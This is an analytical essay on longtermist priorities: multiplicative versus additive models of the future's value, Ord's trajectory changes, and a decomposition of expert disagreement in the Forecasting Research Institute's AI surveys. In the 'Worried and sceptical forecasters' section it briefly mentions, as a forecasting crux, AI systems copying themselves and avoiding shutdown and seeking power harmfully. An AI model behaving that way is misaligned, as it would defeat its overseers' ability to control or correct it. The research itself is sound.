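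MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on F is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on S, which roughly cancels out its greater neglectedness. They also put the scale of F at 100 times that of S, so together their guesses make work on F between 10 and 1,000 times as valuable as work on S. Yet they conclude only that it is "at least in the same ballpark", and MacAskill isn't confident that it is the higher priority.

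## Adding and multiplying the parts of value

In MacAskill and Trammell's model, F covers everything that could go well or badly once humanity has survived. To find out what F depends on, researchers can split value further, either into each year's contribution or into qualities such as happiness, freedom and scale. Adding up the years is natural, but some philosophers think the qualities multiply. The difference is large, since five qualities that each score 0.5 have an average of 0.5 but a product of about 0.03.

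### Value as the area under a curve

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws the future as a curve. Time runs along the bottom, and the height of the curve at any moment is how much value humanity is achieving then, in units per year. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve. If A is the average height and T is the number of years humanity lasts, then

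value of the future = A × T.

On the simplest utilitarian view, the height is all the happiness in the world at that moment minus all the suffering. It could also include art or knowledge, or subtract something for inequality. Ord requires only that amounts of value can be added together and that each amount belongs to a particular time.

The requirement about time excludes some moral views, such as the view that all that matters is the average happiness of everyone who ever lives. On that view, a century of people who score 6 out of 10 would improve history if everyone else averaged 5, and make it worse if everyone else averaged 7. The century has no fixed value to add to the total, so no curve can represent this view.

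Ord gives distant years the same weight as the present. Economists usually give later benefits less weight, often because people will be richer by then and benefit less from each extra dollar. That reason doesn't apply to a curve that measures value itself.

### Four ways to change the curve

Ord compares four kinds of small, permanent change. An *advancement* moves the whole future d years earlier. A *speed-up* takes humanity through the same history g times as fast. A *gain* adds a fixed k units of value every year, and an *enhancement* multiplies each year's value by m.

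For example, suppose humanity lasts another million years, and value rises in a straight line from 1 unit a year today to 9 at the end. The average is 5, so the future is worth 5 million units. The table shows what each change would add to this future, to one that lasts twice as long, and to one that lasts a million years but rises to 99, with an average of 50. v(0) is the value per year today, and v(T) is the value per year at the end.

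| Change | Formula | Units added | Future twice as long | Future rising to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | (v(T) − v(0)) × d | 8 | 8 | 98 |
| Speed-up of 1 percent | (v(T) − A) × (1 − 1/g) × T | 39,600 | 79,200 | 485,000 |
| Gain of 0.01 units a year | k × T | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Enhancement of 1 percent | (m − 1) × A × T | 50,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |

An advancement is worth little because it only replaces one year at today's level with one more year at the final level. This is worth more if the future reaches a higher level, but the future's length makes no difference. A gain builds up over time, so it is worth more in a longer future, but its value doesn't depend on how good everything else becomes. Speed-ups and enhancements are worth more if the future is longer or reaches a higher level.

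A real improvement is an enhancement if it grows with civilisation and a gain if it doesn't. Better lives for animals on Earth would be a gain, because settling other planets wouldn't add animals to this one. Better moral understanding is more like an enhancement, since a larger civilisation would apply it to more lives.

The formulas for advancements and speed-ups assume that humanity ends on a fixed date, for example because the sun burns out. If humanity will instead destroy itself with some technology it is bound to develop, faster progress brings the end closer. A one-year advancement then only removes a year at today's level, which loses 1 unit, and the 1 percent speed-up loses about 49,500 units. Faster progress could still be worthwhile if it helped humanity skip some of the danger, or if it favoured safety over dangerous technology.

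Ord's formulas can also be used to compare these changes with reducing existential risk. Raising the chance of surviving the near future from 80 to 81 percent multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80 = 1.0125. That is as good as an enhancement of 1.25 percent and, in the example, nearly 8,000 times as good as a one-year advancement. Ord thinks advancing civilisation by a year might take an effort comparable to everyone alive working for a year.

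A change counts as permanent only if it would never have happened otherwise. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so its first inventors probably made it arrive sooner but did not permanently speed up history. Most proposed enhancements might also happen anyway, unless they improve humanity's values shortly before lock-in.

### When value is a sum and when it is a product

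Ord adds up the value of each year but doesn't say how that value depends on qualities such as happiness and freedom. In the 1970s, the decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked out the conditions under which one can write the value of an outcome as a sum or a product of its qualities. Their approach, *multi-attribute utility theory*, starts from the gambles a person would accept.

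Suppose we score happiness h and freedom f from 0 (the worst level) to 1 (the best), spacing the scores so that a certain 0.5 is exactly as good as a coin flip between 0 and 1. A future that is worst on both is worth 0 and one that is best on both is worth 1. If a person's choices between gambles on happiness don't depend on how much freedom there is, and their choices about freedom don't depend on happiness, then

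value = p × h + q × f + (1 − p − q) × h × f.

Here p is the value of a perfectly happy future with no freedom, and q is the value of a perfectly free future with no happiness. Keeney and Raiffa call the condition *utility independence*. It concerns what people value, so it doesn't depend on whether happy societies are likely to be free.

If p and q add up to 1, the last term disappears and value is a weighted sum. If both are 0, only the last term is left and value is a pure product. A pure product implies that a joyful society without freedom is worth no more than the worst future on the scale, which is a very strong claim. When h and f are both 0.5, a weighted sum gives 0.5 and the product gives 0.25. With the same h and f, setting p and q to 0.2 each gives 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35.

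We can test whether a sum fits someone's values by offering them two gambles. In one, a coin flip decides whether the future is perfect or worst on both happiness and freedom. In the other, it decides whether people are perfectly happy without freedom or perfectly free without happiness. Each quality has a 50 percent chance of being perfect either way, so someone who adds the qualities should be indifferent. This indifference is the stricter condition called *additive independence*. People who prefer the first gamble value each quality more when the other is present, so a sum would overrate lopsided futures.

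With five qualities, the formula has a separate term for every combination, 31 in all, and we would have to estimate 30 of their weights. If utility independence holds for every group of qualities as well as for each one alone, five weights are enough:

1 + K × value = (1 + K × w₁ × x₁) × (1 + K × w₂ × x₂) × … × (1 + K × w₅ × x₅).

Each x is a future's score on one quality, and each w is the value of a future that is perfect on that quality and worst on the other four. The constant K is set so that a future that is perfect on everything is worth 1. If the weights add up to 1, the formula becomes a weighted sum. As the weights shrink towards 0, it approaches a pure product.

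### Five factors

The case for multiplying comes from *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025). The paper describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and very happy lives, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. It lists mistakes that could make such a world lose most of its potential without anyone noticing. People might treat digital minds as property when those minds deserve rights. They might stay in the solar system when a galaxy could hold billions of times as much flourishing. They might fill the universe with blissful machines that have no knowledge or friendships, which would be a triumph if only experiences matter but a disaster if knowledge and friendship matter too.

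One toy model treats the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected product of five factors is 0.5⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. The expected average of the same five factors is 0.5.

| Five independent factors | Product |
|---|---|
| Median future | 0.009 |
| Expected value | 0.031 |
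| 75th percentile | 0.034 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 |

Three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, and the expected value is over three times the median because a few excellent futures raise it. When scores are multiplied, a single score near zero makes a future nearly worthless. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021.

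Moorhouse and MacAskill call the future at the 99.9th percentile the best feasible one here, though elsewhere they use the 99.99th. With the 99.99th, F is 0.031/0.64, or about 5 percent. That is at the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range MacAskill gives in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), up from less than 1 percent in an earlier book. The agreement is weak evidence for the model, because nobody has a way to count the factors. Four factors would make F about 8 percent, and six would make it about 3 percent.

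A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum post summarising the essay, asked whether much of the value might lie in the best 0.01 percent of futures, which fall beyond the yardstick. In the five-factor model, those futures contribute less than half a percent of the expected value. On a more extreme moral view, they could contribute most of it, which would make the scale misleading.

Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplying the parts of value by comparing value with wealth, whose distribution is roughly what we would expect if many factors multiplied to produce it. They also compare it with the value of individual lives, since the life of someone who has everything except relief from severe depression may be closer to average than to excellent. The comparison with wealth shows that causes often multiply, but whether the things we ultimately value multiply is a moral question.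 The comparison with individual lives is more relevant, though it suggests only that one serious flaw removes much of a life's value, not that it removes all of it.

Keeney and Raiffa's formula shows how much the weaker claim matters. The table keeps the same five independent, equally weighted factors and changes only how they combine.

| How the factors combine | Four perfect, one at zero | Expected value |
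|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One perfect factor alone is worth 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| One perfect factor alone is worth 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Pure product | 0 | 0.03 |

Someone who thinks that one complete failure removes about two thirds of a future's value should expect more than four times as much value as the pure product gives. The expected product also depends on the range chosen for the scores. If each factor fell between 0.5 and 1, it would be 0.75⁵ = 0.24. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer the numbers as an illustration and don't derive the range from evidence about how societies behave.

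### When the factors move together

Independence also lowers the expected value. If all five factors always had the same score u, the value would be u⁵, which averages 1/6, or about 0.17, as u ranges from 0 to 1. That is more than five times the expected value with independent factors, although each factor still averages 0.5. For n factors, the expected value is 1/(n + 1) instead of 1/2ⁿ.

A simpler case shows why. If two factors are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, their product is 1 only when both are 1. This happens a quarter of the time if the factors are independent and half the time if they are perfectly correlated. Correlation doesn't change their expected average, because each success adds the same amount whatever happens to the other factor.

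MacAskill points out an awkward political consequence of this. One person making all the important decisions might get them all right, while many separate decision-makers would almost certainly get some wrong. A single decision-maker could therefore be better in expectation, even with somewhat worse judgement on each issue. In the five-factor model, if the single decision-maker's scores ranged only from 0 to 0.72, averaging 0.36 instead of 0.5, the expected value would be the same as with independent decisions.

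MacAskill finds the argument intriguing, but thinks the terrible record of centralised power is a reason to handle it with care. The model is also biased towards the ruler in two ways. First, it assumes that the ruler's mistakes are perfectly correlated and everyone else's are independent, but one person can be wise about animals and foolish about space, and voters in a democracy bring the same habits of thought to every issue. Second, its lowest possible value is 0, so it leaves out the possibility that a cruel ruler who controlled everything could make the future worse than nothing.

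Some ways to make the factors succeed together are less dangerous. Forethought recommends AI tools that help people reason and deliberate, which could improve many decisions at once. The size of this benefit depends on how uneven the factors are. If all five are at 0.5, adding 0.1 to one of them raises the product from 0.031 to 0.0375, and spreading the same 0.1 evenly across all five raises it to only 0.038. But if four factors are at 0.9 and one is at 0.1, adding 0.1 to the weak one doubles the product, while adding it to a strong one raises the product by only 11 percent. If value were the average of the factors instead, adding 0.1 would have the same effect wherever it was added.

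### If value is fragile, is it worth improving?

In the comments on the forum post, Carl Shulman, who has written with Bostrom about digital minds, objected to the argument that a low F leaves a lot of room for improvement, saying that it undermines itself. If the value of the future depends on many factors that people are likely to get wrong, someone who fixes one factor will still be left with all the others. The future might improve tenfold and still be almost worthless compared with the best one.

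For example, suppose there are ten factors and each scores 0.1, so the future is worth 10⁻¹⁰ of the best possible. Raising one factor to 1 makes it worth 10⁻⁹. In a robust world, where wealth, better reasoning and better bargaining lead people to get nearly everything right, preventing a disaster that had a one in a billion chance of happening is worth about as much. A forecaster who thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the world is robust would expect to do as much good by lowering the chance of disaster in robust worlds by one in eleven million as by completely fixing one factor in the fragile ones.

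Shulman concludes that people should concentrate on protecting futures that would otherwise go very well, for example from a permanent dictator with whimsical or terrible values. This conclusion is close to the case for working on survival, but it also covers disasters other than extinction. It conflicts with the argument for a single decision-maker, because a dictator is one of the main things that could stop a robust world from succeeding.

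MacAskill replied that the objection depends on the number of factors. It works if there are a hundred, but perhaps not if there are five. In the toy model, fixing one factor doubles the expected value, whatever the number, but the size of the gain varies enormously:

| Independent factors | Expected value | After making one factor perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
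| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ |

MacAskill suggests that the best opportunities may lie where value is a product of a small number of factors. People could also aim at worlds that get all but one factor right, or improve all the factors in a correlated way. Aiming at nearly successful worlds makes sense in the five-factor model. Four particular factors all score above 0.5 in about 6 percent of futures, and these futures account for 32 percent of the gain from perfecting the fifth.

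But *No Easy Eutopia* gives little reason to think the number is small. It lists thirteen kinds of mistake, from population ethics to theories of decision-making, and says the list is far from complete. If each were an independent factor between 0 and 1, the expected value would be 2⁻¹³, and F would be about 0.4 percent, less than a tenth of the lowest figure in MacAskill's range. A defender of that range could argue that many of the thirteen are minor, or that whether people avoid one is correlated with whether they avoid the others. The second answer concedes much of Shulman's point, because most of the value would then lie in worlds where people generally get things right.

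MacAskill largely accepts this where success comes from people converging on good values. Forethought makes a similar argument with numbers. Suppose that people's values never converge, and that someone with a billionth of the world's power can expect the future to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if they controlled everything. By seeking power all their life, they might increase their share a hundredfold, raising that fraction to a millionth. If values do converge, with S at 80 percent and F at 10 percent, they could do as much good by adding a thousandth of a percentage point to S, or about a ten-thousandth of a point to F. Forethought thinks a person could probably do that without seeking power, so decisions should give more weight to worlds where values converge.

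### Moral views with a ceiling

A great future could also be easy to reach if morality doesn't demand much. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if many likely futures come close to the best feasible one, and "fussy" if very few do. Their test is how often a future would achieve at least half the value of the best feasible one if people made no special effort to promote what is best. In the five-factor model, about 0.6 percent of futures reach that level, which makes it fussy by their rough threshold of 1 percent.

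Multiplying the parts suits moral views on which value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these views an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. The resources also have to go to the right things. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses probably produce far more value than nearly all others, just as the best experiences in life seem far better than most good ones. A society that used only a tiny share of the resources, or used them in ways far from the best, would therefore lose nearly all the possible value.

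If value has a ceiling, doing well on one factor can make up for doing badly on another. For illustration, let value be 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the amount of good in the future and the best use of everything gives x = 100. This function rises quickly at first and then levels off below 1. If five factors each score 0.5, x is 100/32 = 3.1 and the future reaches 96 percent of the ceiling. Even the median future in the five-factor model, with a product of 0.009, reaches 61 percent. The amount of good is still proportional to the product of the factors, but the value of the future is not.

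Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that few views with a ceiling are this easygoing. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, then humanity's contribution is tiny compared with the total. Over such a small range the curve is almost straight, so value is again nearly proportional to resources. For a view to be this easygoing, the ceiling has to apply to the difference humanity makes and be low enough for humanity to get near it.

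Even then, the result depends on whether the view applies the ceiling to good and bad things separately before subtracting, or to the net total. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future containing 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one containing 5 units of good and nothing bad. If the value of x units levels off as 1 − e⁻ˣᐟ², the separate method gives 0.99 − 0.39 = 0.60 for the first future and 0.92 for the second. The joint method gives 0.99 and 0.92, which reverses the ranking.

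The separate method makes great futures very hard to reach. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star achieves half the maximum possible value from good things, and that bad things count equally. A civilisation that fills the universe but devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things would then contain a star system's worth of bad things, enough to cancel half the value.

Only the joint method makes great futures easy to reach. Under this method, a future with a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad things is worth nothing, but adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would make it a great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible that so small a change could matter that much.

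A commenter on the forum post suggested avoiding this by multiplying people's average wellbeing by a function of their number that levels off as the population grows. One more happy galaxy would then barely change the result, so value can be a product and still have a ceiling. One of the essay's authors replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed a view of this kind and that it does avoid the problem. But the value of one group would depend on how many other people there are, so Ord's method of adding up separate pieces would fail. The author also thought the view probably makes near-term extinction look good in expectation, because nothing limits how bad a terrible future can be.

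Trade between groups with different values could also make great futures easier to reach. Forethought warns that the same bargaining could lead to threats, in which one group promises to create something another group hates unless it gets its way. Whether trade leads to a great future then depends on the moral view and on whether anyone carries out such threats:

| Moral view | Trade without threats | Trade with some threats carried out |
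|---|---|---|
| No ceiling, value proportional to resources | Unlikely, unless other groups want compatible things | Uncertain at best |
| Ceiling, good and bad counted separately | Likely | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than nothing |
| Ceiling, good and bad counted jointly | Likely | Likely, unless bad things weigh much more than good |

MacAskill thinks that Shulman's argument fails for easygoing moral views. If value has a low ceiling, humanity could achieve 80 percent of the maximum instead of a tiny fraction, but that alone is not a good reason to focus on that possibility. Percentages on different moral views have no common unit, so one view's 100 percent might represent far more value than another's.

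Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three utilitarian views that a person finds equally plausible. A common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on the view that sets no upper limit on value, and 0.8 on the two views that do. The average is 0.53, so a guaranteed common-sense utopia would be as good as a 53 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 47 percent chance of extinction. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view.

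That assumption has an odd implication. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On the view with no limits, this made the best feasible future vastly better. Someone who always counted that future as 1 would have had to shrink the value of everything else on that view to less than a billionth of its previous figure. Learning that the universe was larger would therefore have left the view with almost no influence on their decisions.

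Other ways of matching the views favour different plans. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan with an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of a eutopia (their word for a near-best future) and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70 percent chance of a eutopia, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. Averaging the views with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 strongly favours the cautious plan and ranks the ambitious one far below extinction. If they instead match the views pair by pair, according to which outcomes each pair seems to value equally, the ambitious plan scores much higher than the cautious one.

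## How much disagreement each dimension explains

People may rank the same plans differently because they disagree about morality, but much of the disagreement about AI is over what will happen. Two forecasters who give different figures for economic growth in 2030 may disagree about how capable AI will be, or about how capable AI would affect the economy. By splitting their forecasts by scenario, they can find out how much each disagreement contributes to the difference.

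### Splitting the spread into parts

Statisticians measure how far a set of forecasts spreads by its *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. Let Y be economic growth and S the scenario that the world ends up in. Writing E for an average, the *law of total variance* is

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

The first term is the average spread of growth within a scenario. The second is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates. The same law then divides each term into forecasters' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them, which makes four parts.

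For example, suppose two forecasters both expect growth of 2 percent a year unless AI progress is rapid. Within any scenario, each forecaster's distribution for growth has a variance of 1. In the first case, they agree that rapid progress would bring 4 percent growth, but one gives it a 30 percent chance and the other 10 percent. In the second case, both give it a 20 percent chance, but one expects it to bring 6 percent growth and the other 2 percent.

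| Source of the spread | They disagree about the chance of rapid progress | They disagree about its effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0 | 0.80 |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.04 | 0 |
| Total variance | 1.64 | 2.44 |

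The 0.04 is 0.1² × 2², because each forecaster's probability is 10 points from the forecasters' average of 20 percent and the scenarios' growth rates are 2 points apart. The 0.80 in the other column is the 20 percent chance of rapid progress times 2², because each forecaster is 2 points from the forecasters' average of 4 percent growth.

In the first case, one forecaster thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as the other does, but this disagreement explains only about 2 percent of the total variance. Disagreement about how likely each scenario is matters little when growth is similar across the scenarios.

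### What economists disagree about

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts contacted completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and region.

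Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it. A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people can. Respondents then forecast the American economy, both overall and under each scenario.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability | Their median growth forecast, 2025–2029 |
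|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Assist people, and do half of the freelance coding jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Do almost all coding jobs that take a person five days, and wash dishes as fast as people | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most mental and physical tasks, and cut years of research to months or days | 14.0% | 3.3% |

The median economist forecast growth of 2.5 percent a year without assuming a scenario. Weighting the three conditional forecasts by the probability of each scenario gives 2.47 percent, so the answers are consistent, though medians need not average out exactly.

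In the rapid-progress scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.5 percent for 2045 to 2049, superforecasters 4 percent and AI experts 5.3 percent. Karger and colleagues summarise the experts' view as around 4 percent. That would match America's postwar boom but is far below the 30 percent that some writers on explosive growth discuss. Economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62 to 55 percent by 2050 in this scenario.

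The economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress but still expected growth close to its recent trend. They wrote that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that they expected shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars to hold growth back. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to bring scientific breakthroughs big enough to outweigh these obstacles.

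The variance decomposition suggests that the dispute is more about the economics than about how fast AI will improve. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, saying that it is "about the AI, not about the economics". The table gives the economists' results as shares of the total variance.

| Forecast | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Own uncertainty about which scenario | Disagreement about which scenario |
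|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

Economists' disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth in 2030 is roughly fifty times as large as their disagreement about which level will arrive. Both are small next to each economist's own uncertainty, which makes up more than 80 percent of the variance, and even an economist who knew which level would arrive would be very unsure about growth.

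### Could the method have produced this result?

The decomposition uses only two scenarios, rapid progress and slow and moderate progress combined, because respondents gave a full range of outcomes only for rapid progress and for their overall forecast. The researchers used those answers to work out what respondents' forecasts implied for the combined scenario. Depending on the question, 11 to 21 percent of the economists' answers implied something impossible, such as a negative variance, and the researchers left these out.

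Combining slow with moderate progress hides a disagreement about AI. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a chance of about 17 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. The decomposition counts this as disagreement within a scenario, but the effect can't be large because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. Even if half of the economists were certain of slow progress and half of moderate progress, the difference would add a variance of 0.3² = 0.09. That is around 4 percent of the total variance of about 2.2, compared with 16.1 percent for all disagreement within scenarios.

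Each scenario combines research, coding, creative work and robotics, so two respondents who assumed "rapid" progress may also have had different kinds of AI in mind. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics. They think the effect is limited because respondents whose written reasons departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

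The result depends most on how little the surveyed economists expect rapid progress to add to growth, which is only about one percentage point. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year. If the economists had expected 15 percent growth under rapid progress and changed nothing else, the gap between scenarios would be about 13 times as wide. The variance due to disagreement about the scenario grows with the square of that gap, so it would rise from 0.3 to about 50 on a scale where today's total variance is 100. That is about three times the 16.1 due to disagreement within scenarios.

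Cunningham could therefore be right about a group in which everyone expects very capable AI to transform the economy. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme views about AI. They also suggest respondents may have stayed too close to the historical data the survey prominently displayed.

### Risks and benefits under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month, in a panel due to run for three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) report that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their early forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. In the economists' growth forecasts, disagreement accounted for only about a sixth.

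In the panel's ninth wave, from May and June 2026, forecasters estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size:

| By | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
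| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This is a lower bar than existential catastrophe, since humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people. It also leaves out disasters that kill nobody, such as permanent disempowerment.

Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent. The institute calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI, and the median was 67 percent under rapid progress and roughly 30 percent under slow progress. If the 2 percent risk from AI under slow progress is 30 percent of the total, the total is about 7 percent, which leaves about 5 percent for pandemics, wars and other causes that don't involve AI. The same calculation for rapid progress also leaves about 5 percent. These figures are approximate because medians don't combine exactly, but they suggest that experts expect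 faster AI progress to raise the risk from AI and leave other risks about the same.

Experts who attributed a high share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so a disaster without AI is hard to imagine. Their answers depend partly on what counts as "AI-related". For example, an engineered pandemic could be classified either way if the makers of the virus had used a chatbot.

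A fivefold difference in risk still explains little of the uncertainty about whether a catastrophe will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports an overall expert estimate of 2 percent for 2050. If slow and rapid progress were the only scenarios, with risks of 1 and 5 percent, this would imply a 25 percent chance of rapid progress, since 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2. The variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p is p × (1 − p), which is 0.0196 here. The difference between the scenarios accounts for 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.04² = 0.0003 of that, or about 1.5 percent. Learning how fast AI improves would change a forecaster's estimate of the risk, but even with rapid progress the estimated chance of a catastrophe is only 5 percent.

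The pace of AI matters much more for some outcomes than for others. The table shows three forecasts from the tenth wave, which ran in June and July 2026, and a cybercrime forecast from the ninth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the three from the tenth wave.

| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
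|---|---|---|
| Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| World life satisfaction in 2040, from 0 to 10 | about 5.5 | about 5.5 |

Life satisfaction has barely moved in over a decade, and forecasters noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor COVID-19 changed it much. On these forecasts, someone who cares mainly about life satisfaction would learn almost nothing about it from knowing the pace of AI progress.

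These comparisons don't show what would happen if governments slowed AI down, because conditional forecasts don't isolate causes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also describes this limitation. For example, rapid progress may be more likely if rival countries are already racing and neglecting safety. In that case, some of the gap between 2 and 10 percent reflects the rivalry, and slowing AI would not remove that part of the gap.

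### Worried and sceptical forecasters

An earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, looked for the source of a much larger disagreement. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1 percent. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 20 and 0.12 percent. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent 31.

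The participants searched for *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would move the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. Years of progress without such a finding would reassure the worried group. But the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair.

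Most other questions would change the views of only one group. The worried group's best questions were about whether researchers would solve alignment, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were poor cruxes for both groups, although people often argue about them. Answering several questions might close more of the gap than answering one, but nobody knows how much more because the researchers did not ask how the events were related.

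The two groups nearly agreed on one dimension, the chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas. The sceptics put it at 90 percent and the worried group at 88 percent. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, which the median worried participant expected in 2045 and the median sceptic in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

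One commenter on the institute's summary argued that the sceptics' refusal to change their minds counts heavily against the case for worry, since people with a record of accurate forecasts had studied it and remained unconvinced. Another noticed that the worried group began its summary of its own view by claiming that many things must go right to avoid extinction, and that the sceptics left this claim out when they described that view. The two groups may therefore have assumed different default outcomes, as Carlsmith and Bensinger did when they argued about futures on neither the path to disaster nor the path to safety.

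### Do the three scenarios cover every future?

The panel uses the same slow, moderate and rapid scenarios as the economic study. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, Bouchard (2025) objects that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress. In that scenario, by 2030 AI can do about half of the freelance coding jobs that take a person eight hours, write songs as good as a major label's, and load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents had no way to say that AI would improve less than this. Bouchard wanted the lowest scenario to be one in which progress roughly stops, and worried that calling this one "slow" would lead people to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

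Connacher Murphy, one of the panel's researchers, replied that respondents choose the scenario that best matches the world in 2030, so the slow scenario also covers anything slower and the rapid one anything faster. He added that the question wasn't meant to capture extreme possibilities, and that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse. His forum post was not an official position of the institute. Some respondents had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

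The "best match" rule turns the scenarios into a partition, provided that people agree on which one is closest. But it makes the slow category very wide, covering both a world in which AI stopped improving in 2025 and one with assistants that can do a day's coding. A forecast "given slow progress" averages over the two. A respondent who ignores the rule and imagines only the published description will give a different conditional forecast from one who follows it. The rule also doesn't resolve the worry about wording, because people can understand that a category is wide and still judge the future by the example they were given.

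Bouchard also found a mistake in how the institute reported the answers. The panel had asked what percentage of its members would choose each scenario in 2030. The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that 23 percent of the members would vote "rapid" and 77 percent "moderate" would answer 23 percent while thinking "rapid" had no chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025. The economic study asked for probabilities, so the mistake doesn't affect its decomposition.

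### How far AI had come by December 2026

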